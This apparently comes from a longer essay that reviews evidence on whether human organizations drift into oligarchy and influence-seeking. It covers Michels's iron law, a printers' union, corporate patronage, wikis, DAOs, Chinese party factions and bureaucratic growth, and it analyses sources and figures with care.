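The selfish leaders in Bendahan's experiment could not use what they took to stay in power. Robert Michels, a German sociologist and disillusioned socialist, argued that leaders of real organizations can do so, even when the organization is designed to prevent it. His *Political Parties* (1911) draws mainly on the German Social Democratic Party (SPD), which Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) describes as the world's first socialist party with a million members. The SPD claimed to run itself democratically and promised to make the German state democratic too, but Michels thought a small group ruled the party.

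### How delegates become rulers

Michels's causal argument begins with size. A thousand people can hardly meet regularly to run their own affairs, and ten thousand can't all hear the speaker, so members have to delegate. Early labour organizations controlled their delegates closely. Many English trade unions picked them in rotation or by lot. Among Italian farm workers, a league's head needed four-fifths of the votes to be elected, and nobody could negotiate wages with employers without a written authorization signed by every member.

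Such rules don't last as organizations grow, because the work becomes more complicated and requires legal knowledge and skill at public speaking, which a member chosen by lot may not have. In 1906 the SPD opened a school in Berlin to train officials. Michels reported that of 141 students, 52 already worked for the labour movement, 49 got jobs in it as soon as the course ended, and 40 had to go back to manual labour. He thought that schools like this widened the gap between leaders and members, though nobody intended it.

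Officials who do the work full time soon know far more about it than the members. They settle important questions in closed committees and give the members summary reports. Drochon (2020), in *Robert Michels, the iron law of oligarchy and dynamic democracy*, adds that officials run the party's newspapers, travel at its expense to argue their case, and get plenty of practice at speeches and meetings. The SPD's leaders also used their control of the press against critics, making colleagues they suspected of disloyalty give up independent journals and publish in the official ones. Members' subscriptions paid for all this, but Michels thought that members had less control as the treasury grew and the press became more widely read.

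Most members accepted their leaders' control. Michels estimated that only between a tenth and a thirtieth of a party's voters joined it, and far fewer came to meetings. He thought the rest were glad that somebody else did the work, and grateful to the veterans who had suffered under Germany's anti-socialist laws. In some branches, a man who had been a member for eight or ten years still counted as "young". Michels attributed part of this deference to the German character, an explanation that fits poorly with a law meant to cover every organization.

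Meanwhile, the leaders come to need their posts. In the SPD's early days, a local representative kept his ordinary job and the party paid him little or nothing. In time, the typical official became a professional. If he had started out in a factory, he could not go back without giving up a middle-class life. His living depended on the party, so he put its survival ahead of its aims. Michels later used this to explain why Europe's socialist parties did not oppose the First World War.

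Leaders who depend on their posts try to keep them. In some places, SPD leaders took turns nominating one another as delegates to party congresses so that they did not have to compete. Resigning or threatening to resign also worked well. In 1864, when a member of an early German workers' association proposed a rule change, its leader, Ferdinand Lassalle, told the members to protect him from such friction or find another president. They expelled the man who had proposed the change. In 1906, 24 of the 27 socialists in the Italian parliament resigned their seats after a dispute with party members over a general strike, and voters re-elected 21 of them.

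Michels thought elites usually change when old leaders take in new ones, and that the old leaders seldom lose power to them outright. For example, the SPD and trade union leaders disliked the Young Socialist movement but could not suppress it, so they took charge of it. They set up a central committee with four representatives each from the party executive, the unions and the Young Socialists, so the Young Socialists could be outvoted two to one.

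### Position rather than ambition

None of these steps requires anyone to have wanted power at the start. Even if every SPD official had joined purely out of belief in socialism, the meetings would still have been too large, the work too technical, and a return to the factory unattractive. In *Michels, Robert* (1968), Juan Linz stresses that leaders who sincerely believe in democracy end up violating its norms because of what the organization needs and how their position changes them.

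The iron law is therefore mostly a theory of role effects. In the Price equation, it mainly affects the last term, the change in people after they take office. The covariance could be zero, so even perfect evidence for Michels would not show that ambitious people are more likely than others to rise. It would still support Christiano's claim about groups, because a leadership that acts to keep its influence is an influence-seeking pattern even if none of its members was unusually ambitious at first. The pattern can also outlast them, since each new official inherits the same salary and the same reasons to protect it.

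Selection plays a minor part in Michels's account. He says that the influence and security of office attract the more talented and ambitious members, which is self-selection. He also thought that the most important quality in a leader was a will strong enough to make others obey.

Selection can also work through who leaves office. Suppose one new official in five loves power, and voters neither favour nor penalise such people. Each year, 5 percent of the power-lovers leave office, compared with 10 percent of the others. Power-lovers then stay for 20 years on average and the others for 10, so power-lovers eventually make up a third of all officials. If nobody may serve more than four years, their share is only about 21 percent. These rates are invented, but Michels's leaders did stay in office for a very long time, and a study of who wins elections would not detect this effect.

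### Objections to the iron law

One objection to Michels's law is that he never clearly defined oligarchy. Linz counts ten things that Michels called oligarchy, including the mere emergence of leaders, a paid staff, central control, the loss of an organization's original goals, and the absorption of opponents. On the loosest meaning, the law is true but uninteresting, since every large organization has leaders and nearly all have paid staff. On the stricter meanings, it is a bold claim that needs much more evidence.

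The best reply is to choose one meaning of oligarchy and drop the claim that Michels's law has no exceptions. Drochon favours a definition by the political scientist C. W. Cassinelli, who held that an organization is oligarchic when the people in authority are free from control by their subordinates, even if they can't ignore them completely. This freedom comes in degrees. Michels's most famous sentence, "Who says organization, says oligarchy", is also milder in German, where it refers to a tendency to oligarchy. The claim is then that leaders of larger and more complex organizations are usually harder to control, which researchers can test statistically.

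Another objection is that Michels generalized from one case that suited him. He knew the SPD best from Marburg, a small university town. Drochon cites research that the Marburg branch consisted largely of artisans, and that its many printing workers tended to defer to the academics whose books they printed. Michels's mentor, the sociologist Max Weber, told him that workers in the big cities were more defiant. Linz adds that working-class organizations were especially prone to oligarchy at the time, because their members had little education or access to information and their leaders could not easily return to manual work.

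The SPD was more committed to democracy than most organizations, which made oligarchy less likely, but its members' circumstances made it more likely. One case can't show which mattered more, so defenders of the theory can't simply call the SPD a hard test. Similar findings from a very different organization are more persuasive. Linz cites a 1959 study of the American Baptist Convention, a church body whose principles made local congregations independent and limited its central organization to an advisory role. The Convention's leaders had also gained power as it grew, its tasks became more complex and many members lost interest.

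The most serious objection is that the SPD's leaders did answer to their members. In a 1910 letter to Michels, Weber wrote that his shoemaker had power over him because the shoemaker knew how to make boots, but that he had power over the shoemaker because he paid for them. Party members had similar power over their leaders because they paid and voted. Michels's main evidence that the leaders had betrayed the members was that the party talked about revolution while pursuing modest reforms. But later scholars argue that most members wanted the reforms. Michels assumed that workers were revolutionary, so he took a moderate policy as a sign that the leaders were ignoring them. Linz also points out that leaders often guess what their members want and act on it without being asked, which an observer could easily mistake for members having no influence.

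Michels conceded that leaders have to stay in touch with their members' opinions, but he said they only pretended to submit. When miners in the Ruhr went on strike in 1905 against their union leaders' wishes, he said the leaders' earlier threats had misled the miners into thinking the leaders approved. If Michels can explain both leaders' obedience and members' revolts this way, neither can count as evidence against his law, which makes it as hard to refute as Christiano's claim.

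A better reply is that leaders follow their members' wishes mainly when a rival could take advantage if they didn't. Michels says much the same in a passage about struggles among leaders, and Drochon builds on this to read him as a theorist of competing elites. In this view members never rule, but people seeking power can appeal to them against those who hold it, and democracy is the constant challenge to whoever is in charge. This view also answers the political scientist Robert Dahl, who objected that a political system can be democratic even if every party in it is an oligarchy, as long as the parties compete.

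Drochon relies partly on a short list near the end of *Political Parties*, where Michels names two principles that regulate democracy. One is a tendency towards criticism and control. The other is a "counter-tendency" towards more complex and varied parties, which Drochon takes to mean that many parties will keep one another in check. This reading is generous, because Michels may have meant that these parties counteract criticism and control by members. He describes them as depending more and more on the competence of the few. His closing image fits Drochon's interpretation better. He compares democratic movements to waves breaking on the same shoal, with each generation of challengers attacking the old rulers in the name of democracy, joining them, and then facing new challengers. The list was gone from the book by the 1925 edition. Michels later supported Mussolini.

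Even if Drochon is right, members benefit from competition among leaders only until the leaders start cooperating. Michels expected them to merge into one group, or to take turns as the SPD's congress delegates did. Leaders who have divided the posts among themselves have no reason to expose each other's failings.

### A union with two parties

*Union Democracy* (1956), by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, studies the International Typographical Union, an American printers' union, through its history and interviews with members in New York. According to Linz, the union was the only one in America with a working two-party system at the national level, and that system had lasted for more than fifty years. The parties ran rival candidates for national office, and sitting officers sometimes lost and handed over to their opponents.

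The conditions that Lipset and his colleagues credited correspond closely to the links in Michels's chain:

| Link in Michels's chain | What was different among the printers |
|---|---|
| Officials have skills that members lack | Printers were unusually literate, and many learned to run things in their own clubs and societies |
| Officials control communication | Local unions were strong and independent, so opponents of the national leaders had a base of their own |
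| Members are passive | Printers often worked at night and spent their free time together, so they talked about union affairs |
| Leaders need their posts | Printers were well paid and respected, so a defeated officer could go back to the trade without losing much |
| Leaders absorb challengers | Old conflicts in the union had produced two lasting parties, and neither could destroy the other |

Most of the leaders Michels described defended their posts because they had a lot to lose. The printers' officers had less to lose because they went back to their trade after leaving office. This reduced the reward for staying in office, much as a smaller pay gap does in Lazear's model.

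The printers did not need selfless leaders either, because each party wanted office and had reason to publicise the other's mistakes. This is competition in Christiano's sense, and it worked inside a single organization. The printers' officers faced voters who knew a lot about the union and could hear the other side, whereas in a promotion tournament a superior chooses the winner from limited information.

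*Union Democracy* can't show which of these conditions were necessary, because the union had all of them. In the interviews, printers who spent more time with other printers outside work were more active in union politics. This is some evidence that the social life mattered, although sociable people may simply be more likely to take part in any group activity.

The printers' union refutes the strict version of Michels's law but only slightly weakens the claim that organizations tend toward oligarchy. Lipset and his colleagues thought that few unions had the conditions they described, and expected most to remain oligarchies. A case study can also show a mechanism at work, as Michels did when he traced how the party took over the Young Socialists, but it can't show how often the mechanism operates or fails. We know that the printers were unusual only because someone looked at the other American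 unions.

### Locals that changed course

Kim Voss and Rachel Sherman examined whether an oligarchy can be reversed in *Breaking the Iron Law of Oligarchy* (2000), a study of local unions in northern California. Many American unions had by then spent decades looking after their existing members and doing little to recruit new ones, even as the labour movement shrank. Some locals had begun to put much more of their effort into organizing new workers, and used street protests and public campaigns against employers. Voss and Sherman interviewed organizers and other staff, and compared these locals with others that had changed less.

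The transformed locals differed from the others in combining three things. A political crisis had brought in new leaders. Some of the new people had been activists outside the labour movement and saw labour's decline as a reason to do things differently. The national union backed the change with money, staff or pressure. A crisis alone could have replaced one cautious leadership with another.

This fits Michels's account of why leaders become cautious. An activist from a different movement has learned other methods and has less to protect than officials who have spent their whole careers in a union, learned its routines and owe their position to them. Bringing in outsiders might also interrupt the pattern of managers appointing people like themselves, but no one tried it until the locals were in serious trouble.

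Whether Voss and Sherman's locals broke the iron law depends on which of Linz's ten meanings we use. The locals returned to their original goals but did not necessarily give members more control. In some cases the national union took over a failing local and replaced its officers, and some members and staff resisted the new priorities because they wanted the union to keep serving its existing members. The union was made radical again by a small group, just as a different small group had made it conservative. This roughly matches Weber's objection to Michels that powerful leaders can be revolutionary.

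The national union's role is the most interesting part for Christiano's argument. It is an example of suppression, since a body outside the entrenched group had enough power to remove it. But the shrinking membership also threatened the national leaders' own position. They might have been much less willing to step in against a local leadership that was entrenched but successful.

We also can't use these locals to estimate how many entrenched leaderships eventually fall. Voss and Sherman chose their cases to compare locals that had changed a lot with others that had changed less. That is a sensible way to look for causes, but the mix of cases doesn't reflect how common change is, just as a study of equal numbers of lottery winners and losers wouldn't reflect the odds of winning.

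### Patrons and clients in American firms

Business corporations have the ladder of promotions that Michels mostly left out, but they make no promise of democracy for their managers to betray. In the early 1980s the sociologist Robert Jackall interviewed 143 managers for *Moral Mazes* (1988), the book behind Mowshowitz's essays. Most of the managers worked for a textile company or a chemical company, both of which he gave false names. He also studied a public relations firm. Many other companies had turned him away.

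The managers told Jackall that hard work and good results were necessary for promotion but did not decide it. Among senior managers, whose competence everyone took for granted, promotion depended on whether superiors and peers thought a manager controlled his emotions, dressed and spoke appropriately, was a team player, and made other managers comfortable. Results were hard to attribute to any one person, so the right supporters could help a manager survive a bad year or avoid blame for someone else's.

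The most important supporter was a patron higher up. A subordinate protected his boss from embarrassment, did not contradict him in public and let him take the credit for successes. In return, the boss gave him chances to be noticed and brought him along when promoted. Groups of allies formed around powerful executives. When a new chief executive or division president arrived, he typically brought in people he trusted, and the old chief's allies had to find another patron or risk losing their jobs. A manager could therefore lose his prospects through no fault of his own, because someone two levels above him had lost a power struggle.

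These groups were less secure than Michels's leaders, who could keep their posts for decades because members rarely used their right to remove them. In Jackall's companies, a superior could remove a manager without a vote, and often did. No group was certain to last, but the practice of rising through a patron survived each upheaval because the winners needed loyal subordinates as much as the losers had.

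Loyalty to a patron differs from ruthlessness and from wanting power. A modest person who liked his boss might do better under this system than an ambitious one who was impatient with his superiors. But the system Jackall's managers described does reward people who can hide what they think and who drop allies who fall from favour, which is close to Machiavellianism. Wang and colleagues suspected similar favouritism at the Japanese firm.

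Jackall's evidence about promotion is mostly what managers believed about it. He had no records of who had applied for each post, and no measures of ability that would show whether the better-connected candidate was also the better one. Someone who has lost a promotion may prefer to think that politics decided it. But many of his interviewees had done well in the system, and successful people usually have the opposite bias. The companies that agreed to let a sociologist in may also be unrepresentative, although it is not obvious whether they would be more political than the ones that refused.

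Mistaken beliefs about promotion can change who gets promoted. If managers think that having a patron matters more than results, they will spend their time courting patrons, and newcomers who want to advance will copy them. Superiors will then find that the people who seem most promising are those who give them the most attention. A firm could end up promoting people who court their superiors even if results originally mattered more, and even if nobody there ever wanted more than a good career.

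## Comparisons of many organizations and factions

With records from hundreds of organizations, researchers can ask how common oligarchy is, whether it increases as organizations grow, and how unusual an exception like the printers' union is. Their measurements are cruder, though, because they can't interview the members of so many organizations.

### Entrenchment on 683 wikis

Online communities suit this kind of study because their software records almost everything members do. In *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, Shaw and Hill (2014) tested Michels's iron law on wikis, websites that users write and edit together. They started with 76,473 wikis on the hosting service Wikia, most of them tiny, and took the 1 percent with the most contributors. After they dropped some with faulty data, 683 remained, on subjects from video games to the academic job market. A typical wiki in this group had about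 220 contributors and seven administrators, who can delete pages and block users.

Wikis don't have the practical problem that Michels started from, because any number of people can take part without meeting and a wiki can appoint as many administrators as it likes at no cost. Konieczny's earlier case study, *Governance, Organization, and Democracy on the Internet* (2009), traced how Wikipedia developed one of its main policies and found many factors that prevented or slowed oligarchy there. But Wikipedia is by far the most successful wiki, so it may tell us little about the others.

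For each week of each wiki's records, Shaw and Hill checked whether the wiki had appointed a new administrator and counted administrators' edits to the pages where members discuss rules and settle disputes, adjusting for how busy those pages were. They also counted how often administrators completely undid an edit by an experienced contributor, someone with at least five accepted edits and no more than a quarter of their edits undone. Administrators routinely undo vandalism, but if they undo an experienced contributor's work, the two probably want different things from the wiki. Shaw and Hill therefore used this count to measure whether leaders' goals drift away from those of the members, as Michels claimed.

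All three results fit the iron law. The table shows what Shaw and Hill's estimates imply for a wiki that gains contributors while everything else in their model stays the same:

| Outcome in a given week | Contributors double | Contributors increase tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of appointing a new administrator | 14% lower | 38% lower |
| Administrators' edits to policy pages | 2% higher | 6% higher |
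| Experienced contributors' edits that administrators undo | 3% higher | 11% higher |

The effects on administrators' behaviour are tiny. Shaw and Hill write that 1 percent more contributors goes with increases of 3 and 5 percent, but their coefficients, 0.025 and 0.045, imply increases of about 0.03 and 0.05 percent. On a typical wiki this is a fraction of an edit per week, and they concede that members might not experience it as a stark shift into oligarchy. The slowdown in appointments is easier to see. On Seattle Wiki, a guide to the city, the number of contributors rose steadily until 2010, but by then nobody had become an administrator since late 2005.

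Even the slowdown may reflect a loss of contributors rather than growth, because the model compares wikis that are equally old and equally busy but differ in how many people have ever contributed. A wiki with more past contributors but no more current activity has probably lost a lot of people, and a shrinking wiki needs few new administrators. If contributors, pages, weekly editors and weekly edits all doubled, the model implies that the odds of a new appointment would rise by about 10 percent.

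In *Is English Wikipedia’s ‘rise and decline’ typical?*, TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill (2018) examined 769 of the largest Wikia wikis and found that the average one grew, levelled off and went into decline several years later. Other users also undid more of newcomers' edits, and newcomers became less likely to stay. In a talk at Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, Hill argued that such communities decline because they become less open to newcomers, not because newcomers stop arriving. He suggested that becoming less open may be a rational response to new problems of governance. An established wiki has more to lose from bad edits than an empty one, so its administrators might guard it more closely even if they had no interest in power.

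Shaw and Hill's study also doesn't show what share of wikis are oligarchies. Michels set no threshold for oligarchy, so they tested only the direction of change. They noticed that some wikis seemed more robustly democratic than the rest, but didn't investigate why.

### When nobody wants the job

A community may also appoint few new leaders because few people volunteer. *Fueling Volunteer Growth* (Asikin-Garmager, Liou et al., 2026) studied administrators on 284 language editions of Wikipedia. Between 2018 and 2025, the number of active administrators rose in about half of the editions and stayed the same in a third, but it fell in 14 of the 21 editions that had the most administrators. Administrators were not leaving at an unusual rate, but 10 of the 14 shrinking editions persistently had too few recruits to replace those who left.

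The researchers also surveyed 2,244 editors on six editions who were formally eligible for the job but had never applied. They found that many knew little about the role or had no interest in it, and that the selection process put people off. Candidates answer questions in public and typically need support from about two-thirds of participants.

Here, qualified people select themselves out by declining to compete. This is evidence against the idea that influence attracts many power-seekers, at least when the influence is unpaid and over an encyclopedia. But it doesn't rule out power-seeking among the existing administrators. Few of them think about quitting, and a stressful public examination is an effective way to keep newcomers out, whether or not anyone designed it to be. To tell reluctance from exclusion, researchers would need to find out who would apply if the process were easier, and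 whether the community would accept them.

Members of online communities can also leave more easily than Michels's workers, who had to give up their party or union. *Emergence of integrated institutions in a large population of self-governing communities* (2018) studied groups that run their own servers for the video game Minecraft and compete for players, who can easily move to another server. The results still support the idea that communities benefit from a strong administrator. Competition between organizations may therefore do little to remove powerful leaders, and might even favour them. But it could limit how they use their power, because an administrator who mistreats players will soon lose them.

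### Votes for sale

Decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) let researchers measure power more directly. A DAO is an online organization that manages software and money, often a financial service. It runs on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain. Members vote on changes with tokens, which anyone can usually buy, and members with more tokens get more votes.

*On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined 48 active DAOs with very large treasuries. In 39 of them, the ten largest token holders had more than half of the voting power. Low turnout can concentrate control further. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites another study that put average participation at 6.3 percent.

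Much of this inequality exists from the start. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) explains that founders usually set aside tokens for contributors and investors, and that later giveaways favour people who joined early. A DAO can therefore be an oligarchy on its first day, before anyone has risen through it. High concentration in a single year shows that voting power depends on money, as in a company with shareholders, but it is not evidence for Michels's claim that organizations become less democratic as they grow.

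Some rules shift votes away from the people who paid for them. Four of the DAOs, including the exchanges Curve and Balancer, share profits with holders who lock up their tokens, and pay the most to those who lock them up longest, up to four years at Curve. This makes it risky to buy tokens for a single vote and then sell them. But many holders don't want to tie up their money for years, so they use an intermediary that locks up the tokens, keeps the votes, passes on most of the profits, and gives them substitute tokens they can sell at any time. One such intermediary, Convex, controls 53 percent of the voting power in Curve, and another, Aura, controls 65 percent in Balancer.

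The holders who use Convex chose to give up their votes in return for being able to sell, which they cared about more. Michels thought most party members were similarly glad to let someone else do the work. An organization can gain control of another by offering a useful service, as Convex did, so Convex's influence is not evidence that the people who run it are unusually hungry for power.

Each token someone buys in a DAO adds a vote, but other powers come only with a particular role. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, published later in 2026 by the same team, examines who can start a vote, block it or carry out the result. In 13 of the 48 DAOs, only approved members can put a proposal to a vote, so even a majority of token holders can't do it without them. Half of the DAOs hold their votes outside the blockchain to save members the cost of voting,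 and then depend on a trusted party to carry out the decision.

Delegated votes are harder to classify. In *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance*, Bongaerts, Lambert and colleagues (2025) studied Uniswap, a currency exchange whose token holders can delegate their votes. They followed accounts that had been among the top five voters at least once between September 2020 and April 2022. Accounts with more votes of their own received fewer from others, so delegated votes did not simply go to the wealthiest accounts. Accounts that had made proposals received about 59 times as many delegated votes as those that had not. This difference came mainly from accounts whose proposals had succeeded.

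This looks like influence people earned through their work. However, a proposer must already control 2.5 million votes to put a proposal to Uniswap's final, binding vote. Some proposers presumably gathered votes first so they could make a proposal, which would produce the same link even if good work earned them no influence.

Connections to a rich backer mattered even more. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invested early in Uniswap, received a large allocation of tokens. Accounts affiliated with the firm received thousands of times as many delegated votes as other accounts, probably in part because many of the others received so few. In 11 votes in which the firm took part, its affiliates voted against it only once. Bongaerts and colleagues suspect that the firm's network makes governance look decentralized while keeping control tight. If so, some of the votes that delegates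 seem to have won from the community actually came from the firm's tokens.

*The Governance of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Kitzler, Balietti and colleagues, 2023) has the best figures on how often insiders control decisions. It covers a much wider range of organizations and looks at contributors, people with a vested interest in a DAO. On average, contributors held enough votes to control decisions in at least 7.5 percent of DAOs. In about 20 percent, they had decided at least one proposal on their own. Routine control by contributors therefore seems to be uncommon, though other large holders could still dominate the remaining DAOs.

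### Factions in the Chinese Communist Party

A faction can win posts for its members even if none of them is rich or unusually ambitious. The Chinese Communist Party is well suited to studying factions because it fills a huge number of posts through one hierarchy, and researchers can reconstruct officials' careers. Its best-known factions of recent decades drew their members from people who had risen through the Communist Youth League or the party in Shanghai.

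*Factions in Nondemocracies* (Francois, Trebbi and Xiao, 2023) uses detailed biographies of Chinese provincial leaders and members of the Communist Party's Central Committee, which includes the party's most senior officials. The data run from the end of the Deng Xiaoping era into Xi Jinping's presidency. The biographies show which officials share a background, but not who helps whom, and two former colleagues may hate each other. Promotions are better evidence that the factions matter, because faction members had a substantial advantage in winning posts. Part of that advantage could reflect ability, if the organization a faction comes from recruits talented people.

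An advantage that stayed the same would eventually let one faction take nearly everything. Instead, Francois and colleagues found that rival factions balanced each other at several levels of the hierarchy. An invented example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose a faction starts with 10 percent of the posts and its members' relative promotion rate, $w$, is always 1.4. After ten rounds of promotion, it holds 76 percent of the posts. Now suppose its advantage shrinks as it grows, so that

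$$w = 1.5 - p$$

where $p$ is its share of the posts. It still starts with a $w$ of 1.4, but after ten rounds it holds only 45 percent, and it never gets past half. A study that measured the faction's advantage while it was small would make a takeover look inevitable.

Several things could shrink the advantage. In a 2018 version of their paper, Francois and colleagues also reported that members of the same faction compete with each other for promotion. An official seeking promotion may prefer a colleague from a rival faction to an ally with the same backers and an equal claim to the job. The top leader may also want a balance of factions, because a faction that fills every senior post can remove him. Other people who want power would then check each faction, much as they did in the printers' union, but without any voters to appeal to.

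The balance can also fail. In October 2022, Xi filled the party's top body, the Politburo Standing Committee, with his allies, and the officials with a Youth League background lost their seats.

### Connections and performance

Patronage can still put competent people in charge. *Political Selection in China* (Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim, 2015) studies the promotion of provincial leaders, from whom China draws its top politicians. An earlier version of the study, covering 1993 to 2009, measures a leader's performance by the province's economic growth and counts him as connected if he had once worked in the same branch of government as someone who was by then at the top.

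They found that connections and performance are complements, meaning each is worth more to someone who also has the other. To illustrate with invented figures, fast growth might raise an unconnected leader's chance of promotion from 5 to 6 percent, but a connected leader's from 6 to 15 percent. In a summary for VoxEU, they wrote that reaching the top takes both connections and an excellent record.

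Their explanation is that an able subordinate is dangerous because he could replace the person who promoted him. In a 2014 version, they suggest that shared work makes junior officials loyal, so a leader can promote competent people he knows without fearing a challenge. They also found that the combined effect was stronger when the provincial leader was much younger than his patron. This fits the explanation if a young protégé has time to wait for his patron to retire, but it could also mean that older patrons have had longer to learn which of their former juniors are competent.

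Growth is an imperfect measure of an official's performance, because a powerful patron might send money or projects to his protégé's province. Growth would then partly measure the patron's help. A connection to a patron is also weak evidence of an official's character. The official may have sought out a rising star, or the party may have sent them to the same ministry by chance. The study therefore shows that connections affect how far people rise, but not that manipulative people have an advantage.

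Performance may also count for less near the top. In *Does Performance Matter?*, Landry, Lü and Duan (2018) argue that economic results matter more for promotion at lower levels of Chinese government than at higher ones, even allowing for connections. In their account, rewarding results lower down gives the rulers economic growth without promoting potentially disloyal challengers into posts where they could threaten the leadership. The rulers might therefore pass over a rival even if they could measure his results perfectly, whereas in the promotion models politics matters more at the top because results are harder to measure there.

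### Do factions outlive their leaders?

Factions that help their members win posts are influence-seeking patterns, but selection among factions can work only if they stay together when their leaders fall. Otherwise, whatever made a faction successful cannot spread.

Many factions seem to fail this requirement, judging by the companies Jackall studied, where an executive's allies had to find new patrons when he lost power. Any faction made up of people who worked with a particular leader has the same problem, because nobody new can join once he retires, and the group dies out with its members. A faction based on an institution like the Youth League can keep recruiting after its most famous members have gone.

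The best evidence of persistence comes from the Chinese province of Fujian. *Factions, Local Accountability, and Long-Term Development* (Fang, Hou and colleagues) describes how the Communists took the province around 1949 and put members of two army factions in charge of its counties. For decades afterwards, members of one faction dominated the party's top committee in the province. That faction probably survived the loss of some leaders. But a man who was 30 in 1949 was only 60 in 1979, so a single generation with long careers could account for much of that time. We would need to know whether the faction recruited people who had never served in its army, and whether those recruits favoured each other in the same way.

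Balance between factions makes the question harder to settle. A losing faction that still gets a share of the posts can wait for a better moment, which helps it survive as a unit. But the winner then can't replace it, so traits that make a faction successful spread slowly or not at all. A leader who shuts his rivals out removes that protection. If Youth League officials regain senior posts after Xi is gone, that will be good evidence that a faction can outlast its leaders' defeat.

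## Budgets, staff numbers and the survival of agencies

A government bureau can outlive its leaders more easily than a faction can, because it replaces everyone who leaves. Like the party leadership that Michels described, it can also seek influence even if few people in it care about power.

### Parkinson's officials

The best-known account of how bureaus grow is *Parkinson's Law*, a satirical essay by the historian C. Northcote Parkinson (1955). Parkinson imagined an official, A, who feels overworked. If A shared his work with a colleague of the same rank, that colleague would become a rival for the next promotion, so A asks for subordinates instead. He asks for two because a single one would soon be almost his equal. When the subordinates also complain of overwork, A gets two assistants for each, which makes his own promotion "practically certain". Seven people now do the work that one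 did before, and all of them are kept busy drafting, correcting and passing round one another's papers.

Parkinson explained staff growth with two principles, that officials want subordinates rather than rivals and that they make work for each other. Only the first describes influence-seeking, because officials who make work for each other would enlarge a bureau even if none of them wanted more influence.

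Parkinson took his evidence from the Admiralty, the department that ran the British navy. By his figures, between 1914 and 1928 the navy lost two-thirds of its large warships and almost a third of its men, while the number of Admiralty officials rose 78 percent, from 2,000 to 3,569. He concluded, with mock precision, that a department's staff grows by between 5.17 and 6.56 percent a year, regardless of how much work it has, if any.

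The figure of 3,569 is real, but Parkinson got the date wrong. Hansard (1924), the record of debates in the British Parliament, gives exactly that number for 1 February 1924, along with the same dockyard figures that he dated to 1928. The mistake matters because the staff was shrinking for most of the decade, as ministers' answers to Parliament show:

| Date | Staff at Admiralty headquarters | Year of the answer in Hansard |
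|---|---|---|
| July 1914 | 2,072 | 1920 |
| November 1918 | 10,637 | 1920 |
| May 1920 | 6,472 | 1920 |
| February 1922 | 4,411 | 1922 |
| July 1923 | 3,541 | 1923 |
| February 1924 | 3,569 | 1924 |
| January 1926 | 3,289 | 1926 |
| July 1927 | 3,154 | 1927 |
| 1929–30 | 2,932 | 1930 |

The last figure comes from the member of Parliament who asked the question, but the minister didn't dispute it. Parkinson compared only two dates, so he missed the changes between them. The staff grew fivefold during the First World War and then fell by almost three-quarters. The only rise after the war was 28 people, and the Admiralty had just borrowed 65 draughtsmen from the dockyards to help design new cruisers.

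He also put the Admiralty's staff at 8,118 in 1935, but the apparent jump probably comes from a different way of counting. Hansard (1925) gives 7,971 for March 1925, including officials at the ports, so the staff may have barely grown in those ten years.

Parkinson was still right that staff numbers did not fall in line with the fleet. Even in 1929–30 they were about 40 percent higher than in 1914. Ministers told Parliament that new laws on pensions and unemployment insurance had created work, that submarines and aircraft had made naval warfare more complicated, and that the navy had hardly any planning staff before the war. The department had an obvious interest in such explanations. A parliamentary committee was less convinced and thought the Admiralty could make substantial cuts without harming the navy's efficiency, according to the Ashburton Guardian's *British Admiralty* (1928). But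 some of the extra staff were clearly doing useful work. In 1922 a minister warned that losing staff would seriously delay war medals and prize money.

The Colonial Office suits Parkinson's argument better. It had 372 officials in 1935 and 1,661 in 1954, although Britain's empire was shrinking by the end of that period. But territory is a poor measure of work, and preparing a colony for self-government may take more officials than running it.

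*Parkinson's Law Quantified* (2008) turns *Parkinson's Law* into a serious model, in which a department's growth rate depends on how soon officials win promotion, how many subordinates each promotion brings, and how many officials quit. The Admiralty's history suggests that growth also depends on whether anyone outside the department will pay for the new posts.

### A bureau that names its terms

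In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968), the economist William Niskanen proposed budget maximization, the hypothesis that heads of public bureaus seek the largest budget they can obtain. He developed it in a 1971 book. He argued that salary, power, reputation, patronage and the ability to make changes in the public interest all increase with a bureau's budget. Heads who want power and heads who want to serve the public would therefore both seek larger budgets.

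Suppose a legislature, which Niskanen calls the sponsor, values $Q$ units of a service at $100Q - Q^2$, and the bureau can produce them for $20Q + Q^2$. Each further unit is worth less than the last and costs more. The gain to society is the difference between value and cost:

$$(100Q - Q^2) - (20Q + Q^2) = 80Q - 2Q^2$$

This is largest at 20 units, which are worth 1,600 and cost 800, leaving a surplus of 800.

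Niskanen's bureau produces twice as much. It offers the sponsor a fixed output for a fixed budget, and the sponsor accepts any offer worth at least what it pays. The bureau can therefore charge the full value of its output, and it expands until total cost equals total value. This happens at 40 units, where both are 2,400 and the surplus is zero. The last unit costs about 100 to produce and is worth about 20.

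This bureau makes too many units, but it makes each one as cheaply as possible, so an auditor would find no waste. If production cost less, say $20Q + Q^2/2$, the bureau would stop at 50 units, because more output would be worth nothing to the sponsor. Its budget would be 2,500 and its necessary costs 2,250, leaving 250 to spend on padding, which it would have no reason to disclose.

The result depends on a passive sponsor, on costs that only the bureau knows, and on the bureau's power to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, thought this an odd description of a legislature, which in reality makes the final decision about budgets. They kept Niskanen's budget-maximizing bureau and his hidden costs, but let a legislative committee pay a flat price per unit and choose how many units to buy. With the numbers above,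 their formulas give these results:

| Who knows what | Output | Budget | Sponsor's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niskanen's bureau makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer | 40 | 2,400 | 0 |
| The committee reveals what it would buy at each price | 25 | 1,250 | 625 |
| The committee conceals this and makes the bureau go first | 20 | 800 | 800 |

In the second case, the bureau quotes a price of 50 because it knows that the committee will then buy 25 units, which gives the largest possible budget. In the third, the bureau has to say how much it would supply at each price without knowing what the committee wants, and its best strategy is to answer honestly. At a price of 40, it can cover its costs on up to 20 units, and a budget maximizer wants to produce all of them. Its answers therefore reveal its costs, and the committee can pick the best quantity. In practice, a bureau that has dealt with the same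 committee for years can probably guess what it wants, which would push the result back towards the second case.

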